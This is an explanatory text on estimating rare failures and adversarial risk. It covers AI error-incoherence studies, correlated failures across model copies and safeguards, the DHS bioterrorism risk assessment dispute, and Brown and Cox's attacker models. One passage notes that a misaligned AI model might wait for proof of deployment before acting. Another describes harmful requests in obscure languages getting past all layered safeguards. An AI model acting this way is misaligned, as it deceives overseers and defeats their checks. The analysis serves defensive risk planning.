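The Alignment Research Center later had more success on a simpler problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied basic, untrained neural networks with random weights. Using the computing power needed for 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that many samples could reveal, with a relative error below 30 percent. But the method relies on the weights being random, and how to account for the structure that training gives them remains an open problem. A developer who wants the failure rate of a full-sized model therefore still has to find failures or extrapolate from near misses.

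### Are inconsistent failures random failures?

If a model gives a wrong answer once and a right answer the next time, its failure looks more like a random one than a built-in fault. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this inconsistent kind. They ran each question or task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

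Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a model writes code that should pass a test, and it passes in 70 percent of runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The average score is 0.3 below 1, so the squared bias is 0.09, and the remaining 0.21 is variance. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 0.7. If the code passed in only 2 percent of runs, error-incoherence would be 0.02, because the model would fail almost every time.

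Hägele and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, errors were more incoherent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

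Inconsistent failures resemble random ones in that each new answer to the same query is an independent draw, so repetition can help, as redundant hardware does. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if it is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 percent of the time, because voting reinforces the model's bias toward the wrong answer. The researchers also found that combining several answers reduced incoherence.

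But random hardware failures also have a roughly stable rate, whereas the rate of inconsistent AI failures differs for every query and tends to rise with the length of the task. High variance also does not mean that a failure is aimless. Suppose a model responds to a query with a well-organised harmful plan once in a million runs. On the scoring used for the programming example, the squared bias is 10⁻¹² and the variance is almost exactly 10⁻⁶, so error-incoherence is practically 1. Any rare failure on a fixed query would score this way, whatever the output contained. The study is good evidence that errors on hard tasks are often inconsistent, but weaker evidence about the nature of rare, severe failures.

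### One model, many copies

A developer typically serves all its users with copies of the same model. These copies have all the same faults, whereas the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had only some faults in common. An input that is likely to make one copy fail is therefore likely to make every other copy fail, even if the copies never communicate.

Suppose a model fails once in a million queries and handles a billion queries a day. It will fail 1,000 times a day on average, but how the failures are spread across days depends on how many queries share each trigger. If every query independently carries a one-in-a-million risk, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 32, so almost every day brings between 900 and 1,100 failures. At the other extreme, the trigger could be something that all of a day's queries share, such as the date or a line in the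 developer's standing instructions. If this has a one-in-a-million chance each day of setting off the fault, the average is the same, but all billion queries fail on the day it happens and none fail on other days.

An intermediate case may be more realistic. Suppose 1,000 apps each send a million queries a day, and each app puts its own fixed text before every query. Each day, an app's text has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the fault in all of that app's queries.

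| What shares a trigger | Average failures per day | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each query is independent | 1,000 | About 1,000 every day |
| All queries from one app on one day | 1,000 | None on 999 days out of 1,000, then a million in a day |
| All queries on one day | 1,000 | None for about 2,700 years on average, then a billion in a day |

A target that limits only the average rate would treat these three cases as equal. Kaplan and Garrick saw the same problem in multiplying probability by consequence. A developer can study a steady thousand failures a day and correct the model, but a billion simultaneous failures might do their damage before anyone could intervene.

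Shared triggers also weaken the evidence from testing. Three million clean answers count as three million trials only if the queries are independent. If all queries on the same day share a trigger, three million queries run in one day amount to a single trial. Reaching the confidence that three million independent trials would give would then take three million days, or about 8,200 years. Testers can do better by deliberately varying suspected triggers, such as the date or the standing instructions, but only if they know which conditions to vary.

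### Faults that safeguards share

Developers also combine safeguards. They may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and use a second model to check its answers. Suppose each of the three safeguards misses one harmful request in a hundred. If the misses are independent, only one harmful request in a million gets past all three. But suppose one harmful request in a thousand uses an obscure language or code that none of the safeguards can interpret. Then about one in a thousand gets through, which is a thousand times as many. Each safeguard would still perform almost as well as before when tested alone.

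*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. The paper examines the conditions for failure but does not give a joint failure rate. To measure that rate, testers have to run the same requests through all the safeguards together.

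## Should the probability of a terrorist attack be an input to a risk assessment?

A terrorist picks the target and the method with the defences in mind, so an attack is an adversarial failure, not a random or systematic one. Analysts have still tried to give attacks a probability. One of the most ambitious attempts was the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the first of the regular assessments of biological threats that a 2004 presidential directive had called for. It was based on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. PRA breaks accidents into chains of events, gives each event a probability and combines them into a risk. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, described the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".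 The reviewers disagreed, which led to a dispute over whether an adversary's choices belong in such a calculation.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts of terrorism often use a short formula, which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, set out as follows:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack of a given kind, defined by its weapon, target and method of delivery. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it. Consequence is the loss if it succeeds, in deaths, injuries or money. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or five expected deaths a year.

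Threat corresponds to the failure rate in an engineer's calculation. Analysts can learn about vulnerability from exercises and about consequences from models of how a disease spreads. To estimate threat, they need to know what terrorists want, intend and are able to do. Ezell and colleagues report general agreement that threat is the hardest of the three terms to estimate.

### How the 2006 assessment worked

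The department's own report is secret, so outsiders know the method mainly from a 2008 review by the National Research Council and from the documents the department released in reply. The review's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* details the calculation, which covered 28 biological agents, including anthrax. For each agent, analysts laid out the course of an attack as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way.

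The tree had 17 stages. It began with how often a terrorist group sets out to attack, then branched by the kind of target, the agent, and the ways of obtaining, producing, moving and releasing the agent. The authorities might stop the attack at four stages and might detect it at the final stage. The other twelve stages were the terrorists' own choices.

Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Analysts multiplied each scenario's probability by its expected number of deaths, then added up the results for each agent. The tree for anthrax alone had more than 35 million scenarios, according to the DHS slides. About 870,000 of them had a nonzero probability and involved an attack that nobody stopped.

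Suppose a much smaller tree in which a group can choose between agents A and B. An attack with A succeeds half the time and kills 1,000 people when it does, so an attempt kills 500 on average. An attack with B succeeds 80 percent of the time and kills 500 when it does, for an average of 400. If experts think there is a 90 percent chance that the group will choose A, the expected number of deaths per attempt is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 400, or 490.

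In a reactor study, a typical branch is whether a pump starts, and engineers have records of pumps. The department had no comparable record of terrorists choosing between biological agents, so it relied mostly on experts. To estimate how often groups would begin an attack, analysts combined historical data with intelligence. To estimate how likely each kind of target was, they compared targets in pairs. For the choice of agent, intelligence experts produced a coarse ranking, based primarily on how familiar the agents were, while Battelle scored the agents on lethality, stability and ease of acquisition. DHS gives the formula that joined the two:

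selection probability = (expert score)^0.6 × (agent characteristics)^0.4.

An agent with twice another's expert score and the same score for characteristics would therefore be rated about 1.5 times as likely. Doubling the score for characteristics instead would make it about 1.3 times as likely. The formula is a reasonable way to combine two opinions, but nobody derived the exponents from terrorists' past behavior.

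The experts also had to say how unsure they were. The analysts turned each estimate into a distribution of possible probabilities, more than 3,000 in all, and calculated the tree 500 times, each time with different probabilities drawn from those distributions. At first they asked the experts conditional questions, such as how likely the second option was if the group rejected the first. The experts found this difficult, so the analysts let them divide the probability among all the options at once.

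### Decisions drawn as random events

The department had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 report, the council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it. Some were in the mathematics or presentation, but the council considered the treatment of the adversary most important.

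An event tree treats every branch as a matter of chance. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objects that some branches in the department's tree stood for deliberate decisions by terrorists, "but such events are modeled as random events". The tree represented a group's choice of weapon the way an event tree would represent a pump failing to start. The review committee thought that for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

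If scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than anyone had thought, a terrorist who learned of this would be more likely to choose it. In the department's tree, however, only the death toll would change, because the experts had already fixed the probability of each choice. The National Research Council made the same point about defences, arguing that a fixed probability will soon be out of date if terrorists can observe what the government does and react to it.

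An expert could in principle allow for all this, but would have to think through the whole attack as the terrorists might, including their chances of success at every later stage, before assigning a probability to their first choice. The committee saw no evidence that the experts had done so. It also noted that, according to the documents it received, most of the experts came from Battelle.

The department replied in a technical review, DHS (2008), which responds to a draft it received in January 2008, not to the published report. The department said that intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decision-making before giving their estimates, so the estimates already reflected the adversary's intelligence. At a meeting in February 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock had defended the idea that an analyst could take that intelligence into account.

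Some evidence supports the department's account. Battelle scored lethality as one of the agents' characteristics, so the choice of agent was not wholly independent of the harm it could do. The published report is also more carefully worded than the draft. The department quotes the draft as stating that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", whereas the published version states that it "does not properly model" them. But an estimate that took account of terrorists' reasoning in 2006 stays the same when the facts behind that reasoning change. The department has answered the charge that the experts ignored the adversary's intelligence, but not the charge that the model had no way to update their answers.

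### Letting the attacker choose

The committee's chairman, Greg Parnell, proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree, which can contain choices as well as chance events. An analyst solves the tree by working backwards from the end, assuming that the terrorist always chooses the option with the highest expected damage from that point on. The tree represents the terrorist's point of view, so it treats the government's actions, which he cannot be sure of, as chance events.

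Parnell's version would also use single probabilities instead of distributions and drop the stages for how often attacks begin and whether the group attacks again. The National Research Council recommended that the department explore such models in addition to event trees. It also described defender-attacker optimisation, in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds, and exercises in which people play the terrorists.

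In a decision tree for the example of agents A and B, the group chooses A because it has 500 expected deaths, compared with 400 for B. If the government stockpiles a treatment that cuts deaths from A by 90 percent, expected deaths from A fall to 50, while those from B stay at 400. The benefit of the stockpile depends on how the analyst assumes the group will respond.

| Method and assumption | Expected deaths per attempt before the stockpile | After the stockpile |
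|---|---|---|
| Event tree: the chance of A stays at 90 percent | 490 | 85 |
| Event tree: experts lower the chance of A to 10 percent | 490 | 365 |
| Decision tree: the group knows what the stockpile does | 500 | 400 |
| Decision tree: the group has not heard of the stockpile | 500 | 50 |

With fixed probabilities, the stockpile appears to prevent about 83 percent of the deaths. If the group knows about the stockpile and switches to B, the stockpile prevents only 20 percent. An analyst who compared defences using the fixed probabilities would therefore overrate those that protect against one option but leave an almost equally harmful one open.

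The last row corresponds to an objection from DHS. Parnell's model assumes that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. DHS thought this unrealistic because a biological attack involves many steps whose effects on the death toll are hard to foresee. Even the government, after a decade of work on detailed models, could not always predict these effects. A realistic model would use the harm that terrorists expect, which may differ from the actual harm, but DHS had even less information about their expectations than about their actions. It also doubted that a terrorist group's aims could be reduced to a single quantity to maximise.

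The committee accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate. The National Research Council argued that if terrorists want something other than the highest death toll, the outcome for a defender who wants to save lives can only be better than the model predicts. In the example, a group that chose B before the stockpile existed, perhaps because B was easier to handle, would kill an average of 400 people per attempt instead of 500. This argument works well for estimating an upper limit on the harm from an attempt, provided that the tree includes every option and the estimates of harm are right. It is less convincing for dividing a budget, because the government could spend heavily against an attack that no group has the knowledge to plan.

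### Probabilities that depend on the defences

Two years later, Ezell and his co-authors defended the use of attack probabilities, while accepting that terrorists adapt and that every method, including event trees, has limitations. They had a stake in the question, since one of them, Steven Bennett, had managed the 2006 assessment for the department. Parnell also had a stake, having designed the model that his committee put forward.

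Ezell and colleagues address the problem of adaptation by stating what each probability depends on. Experts first estimate the probability of an attack given today's defences and what they know about terrorists' aims and abilities. If the government adds a defence, they estimate it again. For example, equipping airliners with countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles might deter terrorists from using such missiles, so the probability of an attack with one should fall. Ezell and colleagues see no fundamental difference between these estimates and engineers' estimates for machines or natural disasters, which also depend on current knowledge.

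The second row of the table shows that revision can work. When the experts lower the chance of A to 10 percent, the event tree gives 365 expected deaths, close to the decision tree's 400. But all of the improvement comes from the experts' judgement about how the group will respond, which the event tree does not help them make. The comparison with natural disasters is also weaker than it looks. A higher sea wall changes the damage from a storm but not how often storms occur, so engineers can use the same storm frequencies for every wall design. A new security measure, however, may change the probability of every kind of attack, including those it does nothing to prevent. A government choosing among ten optional defences has 1,024 possible combinations, and in principle each needs its own set of estimates. A model that derives the attacker's choice can produce these estimates automatically,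 but it needs assumptions about the attacker's aims.

Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge that it is "next to impossible" to determine whether terrorists know about a new defence, or how far they have changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision-makers the revised risk beside the original. In the example, officials would see both 85 and 365, with no firm basis for choosing between them. Gerald Brown, another committee member, and Louis Anthony Cox later constructed counterexamples in which the adversary knows more than the experts do.

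Ezell and colleagues also treat an attack probability as an intelligence analyst's degree of belief, not a frequency, so analysts can assign a probability even to an attack that nobody has attempted.

They argue that stating such beliefs as numbers prevents misunderstandings. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department took the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. When Kent asked the others who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The story is a strong argument for using numbers, but it also shows how unreliable the numbers can be, since people who had seen the same evidence and agreed to the same wording differed by up to a factor of four.

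DHS and the National Research Council committee disagreed about how to represent experts' uncertainty about probabilities. The committee pointed out that the spread of the experts' estimates did not affect the combined distribution of deaths. If experts think it equally likely that a group chooses agent A with probability 0.2 or 0.6, the overall probability of A is 0.4, and the calculation gives the same result as if they had said 0.4. The committee therefore recommended asking only for single probabilities. DHS answered that the ranges were "invaluable", because without them officials would have taken the ranking of agents as firm. The committee was right about the calculation, but readers of the ranking need to know whether third and fourth place might easily be reversed.

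### A ranking is not a rate

DHS analysts also ranked the agents with a simpler method that scored them on several criteria, and the department reported that this confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities from the PRA. This suggests that the ranking was fairly robust to the choice of method, but it does not show that the attack probabilities were right, because both methods could produce similar rankings and still be wrong about how terrorists would respond to a new defence.

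The department also commissioned Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to ask seven risk experts whether PRA was suitable for terrorism. The experts included Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and John Garrick, who had helped to define risk as a set of triplets in 1981. According to the letter that DHS published, five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful tools, and the other two had reservations about using PRA alone. The question was about the method in general, and the experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so their answers are evidence against rejecting PRA altogether, but not evidence that the department had applied it well. The National Academies, which included the Council, have since taken a similar position in their 2023 and 2024 reports on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, keeping PRA as one method among several.

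A tool that is useful for ranking dangers may be unable to show that a danger is below a limit. The DHS analysts had divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents and published only these shares. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary programme of detectors, shelter and quarantine that cuts the expected deaths from every agent to a third, yet leaves every published number unchanged. DHS replied that officials had asked for relative risks and that its analysts could easily undo the division. They could, but the underlying figures would then have to be believable as absolute numbers.

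Ezell and colleagues, who defend the use of attack probabilities, write that it is very difficult to obtain absolute probabilities from experts, whereas relative judgements are easier. An expert may be confident that an attack with stolen medical radioactive material is more likely than one with an improvised nuclear device, without being able to say whether either has a 1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance in the next ten years. The relative judgement is enough to decide which danger deserves more attention, but a regulator who wanted to limit such attacks to one in 10,000 years would need the absolute probability.

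Parnell's alternative also does not estimate how often terrorists attempt an attack. The National Research Council called the stage that estimated this frequency "a distracting embellishment" and recommended removing it. The remaining model covers which attack a group would choose and how much harm it would do, given that the group attacks. In the example, the decision tree gives 500 deaths per attempt, which is five deaths a year if there is one attempt a century and 500 if there is one a year.

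More fundamentally, the committee distrusted the frequency because DHS assumed that attacks begin at a constant average rate, as engineers assume for the failures of a well-maintained part. DHS also assumed that a group that had succeeded once would have the same chance of success each time it tried again. Its formula for the number of repeated attacks contained an error. If each further attack has a 90 percent chance of evading the authorities, the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but the formula gave 1.25. DHS called this a typographical error that had no effect on the published shares.

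The assumption would have been wrong even with a corrected formula. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government changed its defences extensively, and the National Research Council expected any detected biological attack to have a similar effect, whether or not it succeeded. Every probability in the tree would then need a new estimate. When a pump fails, engineers can better estimate the failure rate of similar pumps. An attack also provides information, but attackers and defenders both respond to it, so the rate that analysts were trying to measure may no longer apply.

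## What goes wrong with risk estimates when the adversary is better informed?

Experts estimate the probability of an attack from what the defender knows today. The attacker decides later, and by then may know the defender's estimate, how weak the defences are on a given day, or whether the planned attack would work. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses small examples to show how inaccurate such knowledge can make a risk estimate. It responds to a claim by Ezell and colleagues that an attack probability depends on current knowledge in the same way as an engineer's failure probability does.

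### An attacker who reads the estimate

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too hard, so he carries out the third. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. Revising the ranking does not help if he also reads the new version, because he will again choose whichever attack is third.

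An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has little idea what would work may choose the attack that the defender's analysts rate as most likely to succeed. Brown and Cox point out that if he followed a randomly generated ranking instead, it would predict his choice just as accurately. A correct prediction would therefore not be evidence of the analysts' skill.

Rassler, Clark and Morrow (2025), in *Danger Zone*, a review of how analysts assess terrorism risk, object that this kind of criticism assumes attackers know how analysts assign probabilities. They call the argument tautological and think it implies that nobody should calculate probabilities at all. The objection is fair for these two examples, because an expert who knew the attacker's rule could predict the attack correctly by keeping the prediction secret. The examples therefore show a problem only with estimates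 that the attacker can read. But estimates are hard to keep secret, because a government acts on them and an attacker can infer a good deal from where it puts its guards and money. Brown and Cox's other main examples hold even if the attacker knows nothing about the estimates.

### An attacker who waits

Vulnerability in the risk formula is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. It may change from day to day as guards fall ill or equipment breaks down. Brown and Cox consider an attacker who strikes only when his chance of success that day is at least p. The more patient the attacker, the closer to 1 he sets p.

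For example, suppose an attack's chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes on the first day, whatever the odds, succeeds half the time. If he waits for a day when the chance is at least 0.5, he strikes on the second day on average and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If he waits for at least 0.9, he strikes on the tenth day on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Vulnerability therefore ranges from 0.5 to 0.95 with the same defences. Security exercises held on random days would measure it as 0.5.

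An analyst who knew p could calculate how long the attacker would wait and how often he would succeed. The example therefore does not rule out assigning probabilities to attacks, but it does show that vulnerability is not a property of the target alone. The same difficulty would arise with a misaligned AI model that waits for proof that it has been deployed.

Patience also makes threat and vulnerability rise and fall together, because attacks cluster on the days when defences are weak. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula for failing to adjust for such correlations. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the terms are uncorrelated. Otherwise,

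average of (T × V) = (average T × average V) + covariance of T and V,

where T is threat, V is vulnerability, and the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high at the same time.

This can reverse a ranking of sites by risk. Suppose an attack on either of two sites would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. At site X, vulnerability is 0.9 in half of all months and 0.1 in the rest. An attacker who watches the site has a 2 percent chance of striking in each high-vulnerability month and never strikes in the others. At site Y, vulnerability is always 0.7 and the chance of an attack is 1 percent every month.

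| | Average threat | Average vulnerability | Expected deaths per month by the formula | Actual expected deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Site Y | 0.01 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |

The formula ranks Y above X, although X is more dangerous. An analyst can correct this by using the vulnerability of X at the times when attacks occur, which is 0.9. In its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Research Council accepted that conditional estimates of this kind could, in principle, capture the dependence between the terms and still be multiplied. But it concluded that the simple product was not an adequate tool for calculating terrorism risk, partly because a choice that affects one term also changes the others. The council judged the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state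 of the art. Those models use the same formula, but the timing of a natural hazard does not depend on how vulnerable its target is.

### An attacker who investigates first

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the toll from either to 200,000. The defences do not change the chance of success, and the attacker cares only about success.

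If the attacker learns nothing more, he chooses B. The defender should then concentrate on B, because defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000, lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000, or 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, but cannot find out anything about A. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns B will work, and he then carries it out with certain success. There is a 40 percent chance that he learns B will fail, and he then tries A, which works 30 percent of the time. The expected savings are:

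- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000 lives.

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan. The defender would not have discovered this by revising the estimates after adding a defence, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, because the attacker is responding to his own research rather than to the defence.

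The probabilities of attack by plans A and B are therefore (0, 1) if the attacker cannot learn anything that would change his mind, and (0.4, 0.6) if he can check B. Brown and Cox list a third pair, (0.3, 0.42), for an attacker who can check both plans and prefers A when both would work. He chooses A whenever it would work, which has probability 0.3. He chooses B if A would fail and B would work, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining 28 percent of cases, neither plan would work and he does not attack.

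Research matters only if it could change which plan the attacker chooses. In Brown and Cox's example, research moves plan B's chance of success to either 0.8 or 0.4, and plan A's to either 0.35 or 0.25. B remains the better plan in every case, so the defender can ignore the research.

They describe an attacker who can check both plans as the lowest risk to the defender, because the chance of an attack is below 100 percent only in that case. This is true of the number of attacks but not of deaths. Without any defence, an attacker who cannot do research kills 600,000 people on average, while one who checks both plans kills 720,000, because he never wastes an attempt. Under a target that limited only the frequency of attacks, the change to the better-informed attacker would count as an improvement.

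In the example, the defender worked out the pair (0.4, 0.6) by considering what the attacker might learn, without knowing whether B would succeed. The example therefore does not refute the use of attack probabilities in general. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the attacker's future information, for instance with decision trees, but they criticize analysts who leave it out.

A confident prediction also does worse in the example than a hesitant one. The analysis that Brown and Cox call traditional assumes that the attacker will certainly choose the plan that looks best today. This assumption is closer to Greg Parnell's decision tree than to the event tree that DHS used. Even with the simple formula, experts who gave plan A more than a 20 percent chance would have split the defence.

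Even with the correct attack probabilities, the experts would underestimate the risk if they kept the original success rates. Using attack probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, they would calculate 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 480,000 expected deaths without a defence. The true figure is 720,000, because an attacker who has checked plan B succeeds every time he uses it.

### Success rates that reverse

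Records of past attacks do not necessarily solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has data on more than 2,000 attacks and can strengthen the defences against only one type. Type A attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B attacks only 11 percent, so A looks like the priority. But the attackers know that some of their members are much better trained than others.

| | Type A | Type B |
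|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with type B. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers chose it so often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and every attacker switches to B at their group's usual success rate, the overall share of successful attacks rises from 29 to 49 percent. A defender who looked only at the combined figures would have expected it to fall to 11 percent.

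The conclusion assumes that those rates would hold after attackers switched methods. Elite attackers used type B only 11 times, perhaps only when conditions were unusually favourable. If so, they would succeed less than 91 percent of the time after switching to it in large numbers, just as a patient attacker's record does not predict his chances on an ordinary day. Even the separated data may therefore mislead the defender, which strengthens Brown and Cox's broader argument that past success rates alone cannot predict the effect of a new defence.

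The error comes from treating the 46 and 11 percent figures as fixed properties of the targets, when they also depend on who chose to attack them. The attack probabilities don't cause the error. About 52 percent of past attacks were of type A, and this is still a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next one will be, as long as nothing changes.

### Do small examples matter in practice?

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in *Letter to the Editor* that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate attack probabilities. They also complained that "simple toy examples" do not prove that the proposed methods would scale to real terrorism risk analysis.

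Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They formalized this using information partitions, which group together the situations an observer cannot tell apart. If the attacker can make finer distinctions than the defender, what the defender can observe may not determine how likely the attacker is to take each action.

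This argument proves less than it may seem to, because someone who cannot tell two situations apart can still assign a probability to each. In the example with two plans, the defender cannot tell whether B would work, yet still calculates a 60 percent chance that the attacker will choose it. But the defender has to know what the attacker can find out to calculate this. In the example with elite and ordinary attackers, a defender who has never thought of separating the two groups has no reason to adjust the figures.

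Brown and Cox replied to the complaint about toy examples that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the claim they were attacking, that there is no fundamental difference between an attack probability and an engineer's failure probability. But a counterexample does not show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice, or whether their own methods scale. The National Research Council's 2010 review provides some evidence on scaling. It reports that students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked, had used related optimisation methods in more than 100 studies of infrastructure such as power grids and railways. These studies show that the calculations are feasible for large networks, but not that they predict what terrorists will do.

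Brown and Cox also cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, which by their account found experts' probability judgements about political events slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins pointed to a US military research programme for predicting international crises, which required 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the programme which found that a simple model could come close to that standard mainly by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses every start and end of a conflict. The evaluation is a useful warning about accuracy figures for rare events, but neither it nor Tetlock's study tested forecasts of how terrorists choose between targets.

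Real assessments have often been cruder than the ones in the examples. According to the National Research Council, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant when it allocated security grants, and typically gave threat a weight of only 20 percent. For some grants it reduced the weight to 10 percent, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. *Danger Zone* describes a more recent method that one part of the US Department of Defense uses, which rates probability and consequence from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. It also says that relatively little is known about the accuracy of the US government's past terrorism risk assessments. Without a record of their accuracy, neither side can show how much harm the formula has done or prevented.

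### Planning for a set of probabilities

Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who does not know what the attacker can find out should stop looking for a single attack probability. The defender should instead list all the probabilities that are consistent with what is known, which they call an uncertainty set, and choose the defence whose worst result over the whole set is least bad. This is robust optimisation. If U is the uncertainty set, the defender chooses the defence d that minimises

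the largest expected loss from d over every probability distribution P in U.

If the set contains only one distribution, this is the same as minimising expected loss. Brown and Cox add that for many sets the robust problem is computationally easier to solve than the ordinary one.

For the example with two plans, the expected deaths are as follows.

| What the attacker can find out | Probability of A, B | Defend only A | Defend only B | Split the defence |
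|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 0, 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4, 0.6 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 0.3, 0.42 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence leads to by far the fewest expected deaths in the worst case. It also makes expected deaths depend much less on what the attacker knows, since they range only from 120,000 to 144,000.

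As the first row shows, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker cannot do useful research. A defender with some idea of the attacker's abilities might reasonably reject this caution. Suppose the only doubt is whether the attacker can check plan B or can check nothing. Defending only B then leads to fewer expected deaths than splitting the defence, unless the chance that he can check B is above 62.5 percent. If the doubt is whether he can check both plans or neither, the break-even point falls to about 23 percent. These percentages are degrees of belief about the attacker's information, and a defender who trusts them can hedge without considering only the worst case. Brown and Cox's method is for defenders who have no sound basis for choosing such a number.

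Robust optimisation also depends on what goes into the set. An attacker who could check A but not B would choose A if it would work and otherwise try B, which gives the pair (0.3, 0.7). Brown and Cox do not list this pair. The omission is harmless here, because splitting the defence still leads to 144,000 expected deaths and defending only B to 342,000. In general, though, if the set leaves out something the attacker can do, the worst case in the table may not be the true worst case. If the set includes every attack anyone can imagine, the defender may spend most of the budget on attacks nobody can carry out.

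A regulator could use the worst case as an upper limit on risk without needing a precise attack probability. But the limit of 144,000 deaths applies to one attacker who is already choosing between A and B. Like Parnell's decision tree, it leaves out how often such attackers appear, so the regulator could not compare it with an annual risk target.

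## How do security games plan a defence without a fixed attack probability?

Planners using a security game start from what each side stands to gain or lose, rather than from a list of possible attack probabilities as in robust optimisation. They then work out which attack would follow from each possible defence. They most often use the Stackelberg security game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds.

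The defender has too few guards to protect every target all the time. Attackers could exploit a fixed rota, so the defender chooses each day's assignment at random with set probabilities, for example 70 percent for one gate and 30 percent for another. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching but cannot tell where the guards will be on a given day. He then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for him.

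### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard can protect only one of two targets, worth 10 and 5. An attack destroys its target unless the target is guarded. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

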